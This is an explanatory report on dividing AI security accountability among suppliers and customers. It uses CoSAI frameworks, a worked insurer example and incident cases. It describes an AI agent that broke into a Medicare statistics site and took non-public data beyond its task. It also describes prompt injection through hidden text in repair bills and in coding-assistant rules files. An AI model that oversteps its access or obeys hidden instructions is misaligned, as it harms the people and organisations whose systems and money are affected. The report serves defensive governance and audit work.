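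Two columns of this table apply to the claims assistant at once, and "customer" means a different company in each. The software firm is the customer of a platform, while the insurer is the customer for finished software. If the repair bill counts as user input, the software firm is responsible for it under the platform column and the insurer under the software column, so each company could cite the table to argue that the other is responsible.

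#### Accountability as agents gain autonomy

For agents, CoSAI adapts the levels of automation that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What people do | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no automation | Everything; the system only informs them | End user or organisation |
| L1, human-initiated | Start each action | End user or organisation |
| L2, human-approved | Approve plans before the agent acts | Application developer |
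| L3, human-supervised | Watch the agent at work | Application developer |
| L4, human-on-loop | Deal with exceptions | Application developer and agentic provider |
| L5, full autonomy | Review the results afterwards | Application developer and agentic provider |

The organisation stays accountable at L4 and L5 for setting the agent's boundaries and the rules for human intervention.

One system can operate at several levels. The claims assistant is at L4 for claims up to €500, because staff see only the exceptions. If it also prepared larger payments for staff to approve, it would be at L2 for those. The insurer should therefore record a level for each type of action.

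The insurer chooses the level, but its choice changes other companies' duties. If its staff go from starting every payment themselves to only approving the assistant's plans, the level changes from L1 to L2 and the software firm becomes accountable for the assistant's behaviour. The software firm should have to agree to such a change, and may reasonably ask for more money. The Cloud Security Alliance takes nearly the opposite view in its 2026 model for agents, where the agent's owner can't transfer responsibility to anyone.

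Higher levels also require faster intervention. In CoSAI's example of an override procedure, an incident commander can halt an agent after a safety violation, with a response time of about ten seconds. An instant transfer in euros also has to arrive within ten seconds, so for the claims assistant, a check before the payment is more useful than a quick stop after it.

### Where CoSAI departs from its own rule

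Parties share accountability at L4 and L5, which is an exception to the rule of one accountable party. CoSAI could remove this exception by dividing the job between them. Its description of the agentic provider already includes keeping agents in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what they can reach. The agentic provider could be accountable for enforcing those restrictions, and the application developer for what the agent may do inside the sandbox.

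Another table is harder to interpret. It shows the customer's and the provider's responsibility for five layers under four operating models. The provider's entry is "Provider-managed" in all 20 combinations, but the customer's entry is "Customer-owned" in seven of them, including every layer on rented infrastructure. The two labels can't both be true of the same layer because, according to the legend, "Provider-managed" means that the provider owns and operates the layer, while "Customer-owned" means that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls.

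Perhaps each label was meant to describe only that party's own share. CoSAI's longer tables support this reading. For the platform layer on rented infrastructure, they make the customer responsible for the operating system, model serving, guardrails and monitoring, and the provider responsible for the computers, storage and networks. A contract that copied the short table and its legend would make two companies fully accountable for the same thing, so the longer tables are safer to use.

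CoSAI's table of evidence also lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. In two of those layers this is harmless, because different parties can be accountable for different components. In the platform layer, for instance, the cloud provider is accountable for computing and the model provider for model safety. But for the application layer, the table lists the application developer and the agentic provider, even though the main tables don't make the agentic provider accountable for any application component. This pairing may be meant for highly autonomous agents.

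CoSAI's labels are also ambiguous, because it numbers its layers L1 to L5 and its autonomy levels L0 to L5. "L4" can mean either the platform layer or an agent that people supervise only by exception. If an auditor asks for "L4 evidence", one company might send a report on its data centre and another the results of an emergency-stop test.

CoSAI also supplies instructions for a language model that applies the framework to a company's systems, including an instruction never to leave accountability ambiguous. A model given this document would have to resolve the contradictions, and the user might not notice how it had resolved them.

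### The lines that Microsoft and AWS draw

Cloud companies publish their own divisions of security duties between themselves and their direct customers. Microsoft divides an AI system into a platform, an application and its usage, and the customer's duties depend on what it buys. A customer that builds its own models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, secures the models, data and applications, while Microsoft provides the infrastructure. A customer of the AI platform secures the application it builds and how people use it. With a finished product such as Copilot, the customer still manages how people use the service and secures the data they put in or get out.

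If the platform company in the example were Microsoft, the software firm would be responsible for the white sentence, since it built the application. Microsoft's division of responsibility doesn't include the insurer, because the insurer is the software firm's customer. The software firm would need a second document to pass usage duties, such as training staff and controlling their access, on to the insurer.

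CoSAI criticises existing three-layer models for leaving out training data, the boundaries of agents and the use of unapproved AI tools. The criticism about agents may no longer apply to Microsoft, whose security guidance now lists a separate shared responsibility model for agents beside its general one for AI.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has long split responsibility for cloud security in general with its customers. AWS secures the infrastructure (security *of* the cloud), and customers secure whatever they put on it (security *in* the cloud). In May 2026 CoSAI noted that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI. AWS does have a 2023 scoping matrix for generative AI, which sorts projects into five types, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch. The matrix helps customers see how much they control, but it doesn't list who is responsible for what.

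A model's tendency to follow instructions in hidden text is hard to place on either side of the AWS line, particularly when a third company trained the model. The software firm would have to check both the service's terms and the model developer's.

### The claims assistant's matrix

Suppose the insurer collects the standard terms of all five companies, including its own, and notes who accepts accountability for each of the twelve components. In this invented example, seven components have one accountable party, and the other five need a decision. The model developer accepts accountability for the base weights, the platform company accepts it for the serving endpoint, and the cloud company accepts it for the infrastructure. The software firm is accountable for the fine-tuned weights and the system prompt, and the insurer is accountable for the policy-document index and the user accounts.

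| Component | Who accepts accountability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model developer and software firm | Divide the entry between them |
| Model gateway | Platform company and software firm | Platform company |
| Logs | Software firm and insurer | Software firm |
| Text retrieved or uploaded at run time | Nobody | Software firm |
| Payment tool and its credentials | Nobody | Software firm for the tool, insurer for the credentials |

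The model developer and the software firm both promise good training data, but the developer means the original text it collected, and the firm means the old claims letters it chose for fine-tuning. Listing the two datasets as nested entries resolves the ambiguity. The insurer supplies the letters, so it has to remove customers' names first, but only the software firm can drop a bad letter and retrain the model.

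*Model gateway.* The platform company runs the gateway and the software firm chooses its settings. The platform company should be accountable, because only it can repair the gateway or see whether traffic is bypassing it. But it shouldn't be accountable for a filter that the software firm switched off, so the decision to filter uploads belongs under run-time text.

The software firm promises its customers complete logs, and the insurer promises the same to its regulator. The software firm should be accountable for the logs because it is the only party that sees the prompt, the model's output and the payment request together. But it would then hold the main evidence of its own mistakes, so the insurer should receive a daily copy that the software firm can't alter afterwards.

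*Run-time text.* The software firm should be accountable, because it can fix the code that extracts words from a repair bill once for all its customers. The insurer should report bills that look suspicious. Currently, the software firm's terms leave "customer content" to the customer, while the insurer's purchasing terms call for secure software from the supplier. The platform company passes text along unchanged, and the model developer only warns about it. The case for holding the insurer accountable is that it invited the public to upload documents and knows what an ordinary repair bill looks like. CoSAI's column for finished software would also make it responsible for any user input. But the insurer can't change the extraction code, and its staff can't see white text on white paper.

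Nobody has accepted responsibility for the payment tool as it runs, with a key that moves money. The software firm's terms cover its code but exclude live connections to a customer's bank, and the insurer's terms cover its bank accounts but omit keys held by software. The software firm should be responsible for the tool, including a check that the receiving account belongs to the policyholder. The insurer should be responsible for the key, because the bank takes instructions about it only from the account holder. The software firm stores the key, so it must protect the key and report any leak at once.

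The twelve components take up 14 lines because two of them are split. The letters stand for the RACI roles (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed). In this example, the accountable party always does some of the work too.

| Component | Model developer | Platform company | Cloud company | Software firm | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: original text | A | – | – | I | – |
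| Training data: claims letters | – | – | – | A | R |
| Base weights | A | R | – | I | – |
| Fine-tuned weights | C | R | – | A | I |
| Model-serving endpoint | – | A | R | I | – |
| Cloud infrastructure | – | I | A | – | – |
| Model gateway | – | A | – | R | I |
| System prompt | C | – | – | A | C |
| Policy-document index | – | – | – | R | A |
| Text retrieved or uploaded at run time | C | R | – | A | C |
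| Payment tool | – | – | – | A | C |
| Payment credentials | – | – | – | R | A |
| User accounts and permissions | – | – | – | R | A |
| Logs | – | R | R | A | I |

The software firm is accountable for six of the 14 lines, more than any other party, because it combined the other companies' products and connected them to a payment function. The platform company has an R for the base weights because it must install corrected versions when the model developer releases them.

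### What each party must show

CoSAI sorts evidence into five kinds: governance documents, technical records, operational logs, assessments and statements by third parties. It also suggests the minimum evidence each type of supplier should provide. A model provider should supply documentation of the model and its training data, bias evaluations, red-team results and a software bill of materials. A cloud or platform provider should supply a summary of penetration tests, commitments on incident response and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor reports whether a company's controls worked over a period of months.

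These minimums help the insurer choose suppliers, but they are too general to show that somebody has dealt with a particular threat, so the evidence required should depend on the threat. For example, a SOC 2 report on the platform company may cover in detail how it isolates its customers from one another but omit repair bills.

| Threat | Component | Accountable party | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
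| Hidden instruction in a bill | Run-time text, payment tool | Software firm | Results of a test with doctored bills; a refused test payment to an unknown account |
| Theft of the payment key | Payment credentials | Insurer | The bank's record of limits on the key; a timed rehearsal of cancelling it |
| Planted claims letters | Claims letters | Software firm | A record of where each letter came from |
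| Flood of requests | Serving endpoint | Platform company | Limits on requests; results of a load test |
| Theft of the fine-tuned weights | Fine-tuned weights | Software firm | A list of every copy, with the platform company's access records |
| Two payments of €450 on one claim | System prompt, payment tool | Software firm | A test of the limit on the total paid per claim |

If none of 300 doctored bills triggers a payment, the software firm can be 95% confident that attackers' true success rate with bills of that kind is below about 1% (3 divided by 300). This limit applies only to the tricks in the test. An attacker who thinks of a new one may succeed every time, so the firm has to add new tricks to the test as well as repeat it.

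The amount of evidence should also grow with an agent's autonomy. For L0 and L1, CoSAI asks for little more than a list of permitted tools and ordinary logs. For L2 and L3, it adds proof that approvals or guardrails work and a quarterly test of the human override. For L4 and L5, it asks for regular reviews of permissions and a test of the emergency stop every month or after each deployment. The claims assistant would need the monthly test because it pays small claims at L4.

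### Writing it into contracts

The insurer has a contract with the software firm but not with the other suppliers, so the rest of the matrix binds those suppliers only through agreements further up the chain. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's advice for customers, the insurer should require the software firm to provide an "Application Assurance Report" before signing and periodically afterwards, and should reserve the right to audit it. The insurer should review the firm's own audit reports and penetration tests, check how the firm vets its suppliers, and ask for a few samples of the evidence those suppliers gave the firm, rather than try to assess every supplier in the chain.

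The terms that control STA-11 requires in service agreements include the division of security duties, change management, logging, incident procedures, termination and the right to audit. The Cloud Security Alliance guidance under STA-11 repeatedly calls these "STA-10" provisions, although STA-10 is about reviewing supply chain risks. Somebody probably inserted a control and didn't update the references. A company that copies the advice into a contract template should correct the number.

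The agreement needs to state specific duties for the entries that began without an owner, because a reference to "the shared responsibility model" isn't enough. For run-time text, it could require the software firm to remove invisible characters from uploads, test the filter before each release, send the insurer the results and report any successful attack within a day. For the payment key, it could require the software firm to store the key in a dedicated vault and the insurer to cancel the key within an hour of a warning.

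The software firm then needs matching promises from the platform company about the gateway. CoSAI's implementation plan allows a month for updating suppliers' contracts, which seems optimistic for a small firm dealing with a platform that has thousands of customers and one set of standard terms. If the platform company refuses, the software firm can run its own filter on the text before it reaches the gateway. The firm would remain accountable for uploads either way, but would no longer depend on a supplier that hadn't agreed to help.

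The companies can test the arrangement before an attack. The Alliance suggests that customers rehearse an incident reported by their application provider. For example, the software firm could call the insurer on a Friday evening, report that the payment key has leaked, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can cancel it. Under STA-12, the companies must also review their agreements at least once a year or after a significant change. Adopting a new base model or letting the assistant pay claims of €5,000 would be a good reason for a review.

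## How threats end up with no owner

The insurer found its two unowned components by comparing five companies' terms before anything went wrong, but other organisations have discovered such gaps only after an incident. The same few causes recur, and a reviewer who knows them can often find them in contracts, documentation or diagrams.

### No role for the party

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what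 followed.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a retrospective review | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator find out | 92 |

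Services Australia didn't fit any of the role schemes that OpenAI might have consulted about its agent, because it hadn't bought the agent, supplied part of it or agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI could see what had happened, but it had no contract with the agency and no agreed way to reach it. It sent its warning to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and the warning sat there for almost 36 hours.

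In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also concluded that the government's procedures suit malicious cyber activity but not novel incidents of this kind. The agent didn't fit well into the government's category for attackers. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on.

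Services Australia's staff did the repairs. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which attributes the unauthorised access to models in internal training and evaluation. The EU's AI Act largely exempts that stage. In November the Australian government announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Government agencies also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Such laws would give a developer duties to people it has no contract with. When journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law, the prime minister did not answer directly.

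A reviewer can look for this gap by listing everyone the system could reach, including people who have never heard of it, and writing down who would warn each of them. For the claims assistant, the list would include repairers and the banks that receive its payments. If the only contact for one of them is a general inbox, nobody has taken on the duty to warn them.

### Each side expects the other to act

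For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and academia. The engineers often thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their power or their job, and some believed the work belonged to the previous or next person in the chain. Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that work without knowledge of one another. An engineer who makes a reusable part doesn't know who will use it, so worrying about its use seems like somebody else's task. The study can explain this attitude, but 27 interviews are too few to show how common it is.

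Surveys suggest that confusion about security duties is widespread, although companies with a commercial interest in the subject funded the best-known ones. Oracle, a cloud provider, and the consultancy KPMG surveyed 750 cybersecurity and IT professionals for their *Cloud Threat Report 2020*. Only 8% of the IT security executives said they fully understood the shared responsibility model. That figure may overstate the confusion, because a cautious executive who knew the company's own duties well might still not claim to understand the model fully.

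HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, surveyed 250 IT leaders for its 2025 *AI Threat Landscape Report* and found that 76% of organisations were still debating internally which teams should control AI security. Such a debate doesn't necessarily leave threats without an owner, since two teams that both want the job may both be doing it.

These figures are self-reported. A company could get better evidence by asking a supplier and a customer separately who performs each duty on a list. Suppose the software firm and the insurer spend an afternoon answering such a questionnaire about 20 duties. They agree on who performs 15, both claim another two, and each names the other for the remaining three, which means nobody is performing those three.

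A document's wording can also reveal that a threat has no owner. "Inputs must be validated" doesn't specify who must validate them, so each party can assume the other will. The word "shared" in a responsibility table has the same effect if the parties aren't named.

The problem occurs within companies too. CoSAI describes staff using unapproved AI tools where responsibility is unclear between IT security, business units and outside vendors, so no single group watches for them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends making one named executive accountable for both attacks that use AI and the organisation's own use of it. That executive won't know who should read the logs of every tool, but can settle disputes over who is responsible.

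### A supplier calls the behaviour intended

Ray is open-source software that spreads large computing jobs, such as training a model, across many machines. In late 2023 security researchers published five flaws in it, and Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, soon fixed four. The fifth was that Ray had no authentication, so anyone who could reach the machines running it could run code on them.

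Anyscale declined to treat this as "a vulnerability, or even a bug". In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so the security boundary lies outside Ray and users must keep untrusted machines away from it. It also feared that a built-in login would give "the facade of security" to people who hadn't isolated their machines. It still promised to add authentication later as an extra layer of defence.

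This is a reasonable engineering argument, since many programs assume a private network and weak authentication can encourage people to leave the network unprotected. But it works only if somebody keeps the network private. By late March 2024, attackers had been exploiting the missing authentication for seven months, researchers at the security company Oligo reported. The attacks affected thousands of companies and servers, in sectors that included education and medicine, according to SC Media's *Flaw in Ray AI framework potentially leaks sensitive data of workloads*. That puts the first attacks at about August 2023, before the public dispute. Anyscale's warning in November 2023 came too late for the first victims, though its documentation had already told users to isolate their machines.

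The official record may not have helped much either. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is labelled "Disputed", so a security team that skips disputed entries would miss it. The entry also wrongly classifies the weakness as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. An analyst who searched the database for missing authentication could therefore fail to find one of the best-known cases. The error may be left over from an advisory on three problems in Ray by the security firm Bishop Fox (2023), which accidentally swapped the identifiers for request forgery and missing authentication and corrected them in December 2023.

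Both sides eventually did some of the work. The day after Oligo published its findings, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) announced tools for checking whether a Ray installation was exposed. Ray has also supported token authentication since version 2.52.0, but users have to turn it on.

A reviewer can search for phrases such as "by design", "trusted environment" and "outside our security boundary", because each implies a condition that somebody has to maintain. If the software firm documents that the payment tool assumes "trusted requests", the insurer should get the name of whoever ensures that those requests can be trusted.

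### The duty goes to someone who cannot see the problem

Programmers often give an AI coding assistant a *rules file*, which lists the conventions it should follow in a project, and they share these files online. In early 2025 Pillar Security showed that a rules file could hide instructions in characters that a model reads but that don't appear on screen. In its demonstration, two popular assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, followed them and added an outside script to a web page. Neither mentioned the script in its reply to the programmer.

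*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) gives Pillar's timeline of the vendors' responses. Cursor's maker decided on 6 March that users were responsible for the risk, and maintained this two days later after receiving more detail. GitHub replied on 12 March, the day it received the report, that users were responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. SC Media describes the replies in the same way. On 1 May, GitHub added a warning on its website for files that contain hidden text.

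The vendors' position was reasonable, because the extra script was visible in the finished code and a programmer who read every line could have found and removed it. Only the programmer knows what the code is supposed to do, so it would be odd to make a vendor approve each suggestion.

But the programmer couldn't see the cause. If someone deleted the script but kept the rules file, the assistant could add another script the next time it wrote a page for anyone on the project. GitHub could make the hidden text visible with one change to its website, a change no user could make. The insurer's staff have the same problem with the white sentence.

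Distance in the supply chain can also hide a component. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved. The insurer knows the software firm and has probably heard of the platform company, but it may never learn that a contractor labelled the photographs used to train a damage detector. If its contract makes it accountable for biased labels, the insurer is responsible for work done beyond its horizon.

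A practical check is to give the accountable party a prepared sample and ask it to find the fault. The insurer could put five doctored bills among 50 ordinary ones and hand them to its claims staff. If the staff find none of the five with their usual tools, they shouldn't be responsible for detecting hidden text, even if the contract clearly says they are.

### Safe parts, unsafe combination

Some threats appear only when somebody connects two parts that work properly on their own. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard created by Anthropic, lets AI applications connect to tools and data. In one mode, the application starts a tool as a separate program on the same computer, using a command from its configuration. It is reasonable for an application to run a command its developer wrote, and for a web page to let users change the application's settings. But if the page lets a stranger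 change the command, the stranger can run programs on the application's computer.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described this problem in a range of products and attributed it to the protocol. OX had repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the problem at its root, for example by adding a list of permitted commands to the official software kits, which would protect the projects built on them. Anthropic declined. OX quotes only the word "expected" from Anthropic's reply and paraphrases the rest, reporting that Anthropic considered the default secure and developers responsible for sanitizing inputs.

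The Model Context Protocol security policy similarly treats certain attacks between an application and a tool it starts this way as intentional behaviour rather than a vulnerability, because both programs may run with the same privileges.

OX therefore went to the projects one by one and made more than 30 disclosures. Of the ten affected products it lists, three had a patch at the time of publication, one had a warning, and six had only OX's report. OX sells protection against this problem, and its figure of 200,000 vulnerable installations is an upper estimate. But the list shows the drawback of leaving a shared problem to the companies downstream, because each has to learn about it, accept that it is real and make its own fix. A list of permitted commands would have drawbacks too, and would probably break some legitimate tools.

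It makes sense to hold whoever makes a connection accountable for it. By that rule, the projects that let strangers edit the configuration were accountable for the combination, much as Anthropic argued. But Anthropic remained accountable for a default that made the mistake easy, and it could have reduced the number of mistakes more easily than anyone else.

Twelve components can form 66 pairs, but in the claims assistant perhaps only 15 of those pairs exchange data. The insurer can go through these 15 connections on a diagram and ask who tested each one. The model developer tested its model without a payment tool, and the software firm tested the payment tool with well-formed requests. Both tests could still have passed on the morning of the attack that used the white sentence. When two connected components have been tested separately but not together, the connection between them needs an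 owner.

### When a tribunal decides

If nobody settles responsibility beforehand, a court or tribunal may have to do it afterwards. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

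In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline argued before the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

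The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but it suggests what might happen if the claims assistant wrongly refused a policyholder's claim. The insurer would probably have to pay the policyholder first and then try to recover the money from the software firm.

The tribunal did not need to divide responsibility between Air Canada and whoever built the chatbot, and the airline had told it nothing about how the chatbot worked. A judgment can establish who must compensate a victim without establishing which company should repair the system. Judgments can also be slow. Moffatt waited about 15 months, and a flaw in a payment tool could do a lot of damage in that time.

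### Is one accountable party enough?

CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per component would prevent some of these gaps, particularly those in which two companies wait for each other. Its defenders argue mainly that it speeds up incident response. CoSAI argues that when an incident involves several layers and nobody has clear duties for detecting, containing and repairing it, the response stalls while teams blame one another.

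The Medicare breach gives this argument only partial support. Information moved slowly between Australian agencies after the email arrived, and a named contact could have helped. But 83 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI told anybody in the Australian government. For at least the last 29 of those days, a single company knew about the breach and could have reported it, so even a clear owner can be slow without a deadline.

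#### The case for overlapping duties

Engineers often protect important systems with more than one check. If 1,000 doctored bills arrive and a filter misses 10% of them, 100 get through. Adding a second filter that misses 10% independently of the first reduces this to about 10. A company loses that extra protection if it takes "one owner" to mean that only one check is needed.

The second filter helps less if its operator relies on the first. If both teams become careless and each misses 30%, 90 bills get through, which is hardly better than one careful team. If each misses 40%, 160 get through, which is worse than one careful team alone. The break-even point is about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.10. Two filters from the same vendor may also miss exactly the same bills, in which case the second catches nothing more.

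People can be less likely to respond to an emergency when they think others are aware of it. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students talk over an intercom with someone who seemed to have a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

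The victim needs only one person to act. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of going for help, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as with one listener. On this calculation, sharing the duty did no net harm, but the extra listeners brought no net benefit either. Companies with contracts and auditors differ from students at an intercom, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they suggest that overlapping duties help only if each party has a reason to keep working.

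CoSAI's rule allows such overlap because it limits only how many parties are accountable. Problems arise if a company forgets this and removes a check because "somebody else owns it".

#### Many hands

Another objection is that a harm can have many causes, so naming one party gives a false account of it. Philosophers and political scientists call this the *problem of many hands*. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that the outcomes of algorithmic systems come from a whole supply chain working together. For example, the model, the software firm's code and the insurer's policy all contributed to the €480 payment.

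In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter and colleagues (2025) offer a solution by distinguishing four senses of "responsible" in the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An early proposal for CoSAI's framework, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, lists their work as background reading.

| Sense | Question | Answer for the €480 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The software firm's, once it has accepted the matrix |
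| Causal | Who contributed to it? | Whoever wrote the white sentence, and several of the five companies |
| Legal | Who must compensate the victim or face a penalty? | Depends on the contracts and the law |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Whoever wrote the white sentence, and perhaps anyone who knew of the flaw and did nothing |

A rule of one accountable party applies only to the first row. The second row can still list five contributors, and a court can still divide the loss among three companies in the third. An investigator should therefore record contributing causes separately from the owner of the repair. Otherwise, the software firm may fix its filter and nobody will reconsider the insurer's decision to pay without human review.

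#### A rule that anyone can satisfy on paper

Anyscale, GitHub and Cursor's maker each named the user as the party to deal with the threat. According to OX, Anthropic named the developers who build on its protocol. All four answers would comply with a rule that asks only for a single owner, even though each company named someone other than itself.

Such a rule can favour whichever company writes the terms. A small customer may not notice a duty that a large platform has put in its standard contract, and can't easily refuse it. The *Shared Responsibility Model for AI* proposal lists related drawbacks, including disputes over ownership and differences in how legal, sales, security and research staff see the matter. It also includes a question for reviewers about whether the model is too opinionated.

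The rule would be stronger if it required the accountable party to be able to see the threat, to be able to change the component or require a change, and to have accepted the duty in writing. If a commercial supplier passes a duty to a customer who fails any of these conditions, the duty should stay with the supplier. The insurer would fail the first condition because it could not see hidden text in bills. The programmers who used the coding assistants arguably failed it too.

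Free software is a harder case, because its publishers have often promised nothing and may not know who uses their work. Ray's users could isolate their machines, so many of them met the first two conditions, but downloading a program doesn't count as accepting a duty in writing. An organisation that installs free software should probably record at that point that it accepts the duty, and name the person who will keep the network private.

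Under these conditions, the software firm is accountable for text in uploads to the claims assistant. The platform company can still run a second filter at its gateway, preferably one from a different vendor. To keep both companies alert, the insurer could test each filter separately every month with a few doctored bills. This would also show each filter's miss rate, which a combined result would hide.

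## Translating between frameworks, auditing and revising

The insurer keeps its incident records in one vocabulary, while its suppliers and regulators use others. The standards bodies are unlikely to give up their own terms, so somebody has to build a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one framework to those of another. An auditor then has to check that each company does what its role requires, and all of this work has to remain usable when the frameworks are revised.

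### Building a crosswalk

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They complain that many existing tables show that two entries are related but not how. NIST calls this simplest kind of table a "concept crosswalk".

Building a better table starts with writing down who will use it, why, what kinds of entry it matches, in which direction, and how complete it will be. The insurer might write, "Claims analysts need to report incidents from our register to suppliers who use NIST's terms." That sentence rules out matching threats to controls.

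The author then gives each pair of entries one of five relations borrowed from set theory.

| Relation | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | NIST's indirect prompt injection and the indirect form in MITRE ATLAS | Both mean an attack through material that the model reads |
| Subset | NIST's data poisoning and Burke and colleagues' | NIST requires an adversary, and the other definition also includes honest errors |
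| Superset | Willison's prompt injection and NIST's | Willison also counts accidents |
| Overlapping ("intersects with") | The AI Act's provider and the Alliance's application provider | A firm that builds a product for another company's brand is only the second, and the company that brands it is only the first |
| Unrelated | NIST's data poisoning and Burke and colleagues' model theft | Corrupting training data and copying a model are different acts |

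Each relation between two entries needs a stated basis, which can be their wording, their meaning, or the result of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST requirements that differ only in the order of a few words and in whether the term is "users" or "individuals". The requirements overlap when compared by wording, but they are equal when compared by meaning if both terms refer to the same people.

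Mapping works best when it begins with a sample that other specialists review. Two people could map the same 50 pairs separately and measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Checking the pairs in the opposite direction can also reveal missed matches.

### Why so many matches are partial

A control often contains several requirements, and a full match needs a counterpart for every one. STA-11, the AICM's control on service agreements, lists ten provisions. If another framework has a 90% chance of covering each provision, independently of the rest, the chance that it covers all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In nearly all other cases the match is partial, even though the two frameworks agree on most provisions.

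Frameworks also differ in scope. The AICM's AIS-09 requires companies to validate or block adversarial input to AI systems in general. Article 15 of the AI Act covers such input only for high-risk systems, but it also covers poisoned training data.

"Overlapping" is the least informative of the four positive relations. A program can convert "subset" into a statement that one requirement is an integral part of another, but it can't convert an overlap, because the label doesn't record what the two entries share. Scarfone and colleagues therefore recommend set relations mainly for tables with few overlaps, so they don't suit AI frameworks well. The insurer can still use them if it adds a sentence to each overlap saying what each entry lacks that the other covers.

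### Chains of crosswalks

If one existing table maps framework A to B and another maps B to C, the insurer cannot always combine them to work out how A relates to C. For example, if A covers cases 1 to 10, B covers 6 to 15, and C covers 11 to 20, then A overlaps with B and B overlaps with C, but A and C have no case in common.

Each link in a two-link chain can be any of five relations, so there are 25 possible chains. In nine of these, at least one link is "equal", so the result is the other link's relation. Only four of the remaining 16 give a definite result. For example, a subset of a subset is still a subset, but two overlaps could lead to any of the five relations. Even the definite results depend on both tables using the same basis for comparison. Scarfone and colleagues warn readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

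A safer shortcut is to sort one list of cases under every framework. The insurer could take 100 incidents and test cases and record which category each one falls into in each framework. It could then compare any two frameworks by looking at where they place the same cases. Eight frameworks would need eight sortings, whereas direct crosswalks between every pair would need 28 tables. However, two categories may look equivalent only because the list has no case that fits one and not the other.

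### CoSAI's personas in ISO terms

CoSAI matches each of its eight personas to the roles in ISO/IEC 22989.

| ISO role | Matching CoSAI personas | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI partner | Agentic platform and framework provider, data provider, AI model serving, AI platform provider | 4 |
| AI customer | Application developer, AI system users, AI system governance | 3 |
| AI provider | Application developer, AI platform provider | 2 |
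| AI producer | Model provider | 1 |
| Relevant authority | AI system governance | 1 |
| AI subject | None | 0 |

The eight personas have 11 matches to ISO roles because three of them have two roles each. For example, an application developer is an AI provider to the people who use its product and an AI customer of the platform it builds on. The developer's ISO role therefore depends on which contract is being considered, and a table that omits this condition will mislead readers.

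The translation doesn't work in reverse. If a contract calls a company an "AI partner", the company could be any of four personas. ISO's AI partners also include auditors, so someone who chained this table to another could match a photo-labelling contractor with the firm that audits it.

ISO's "relevant authority" maps back only to CoSAI's governance persona. This mapping is wrong for an insurance regulator, because the persona covers risk officers, compliance teams and governance boards. The closest match is between CoSAI's model provider and ISO's AI producer, although an AI producer may build AI components other than models.

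CoSAI adds a more specific sub-role to most of the matches, such as "infrastructure provider" under AI partner. Keeping these labels would make the reverse translation much easier. But Pivot Point Security's guide to the same standard classifies cloud hosts as AI *providers*, so the insurer's cloud company could get a different main role depending on the reading.

### The AICM's mappings

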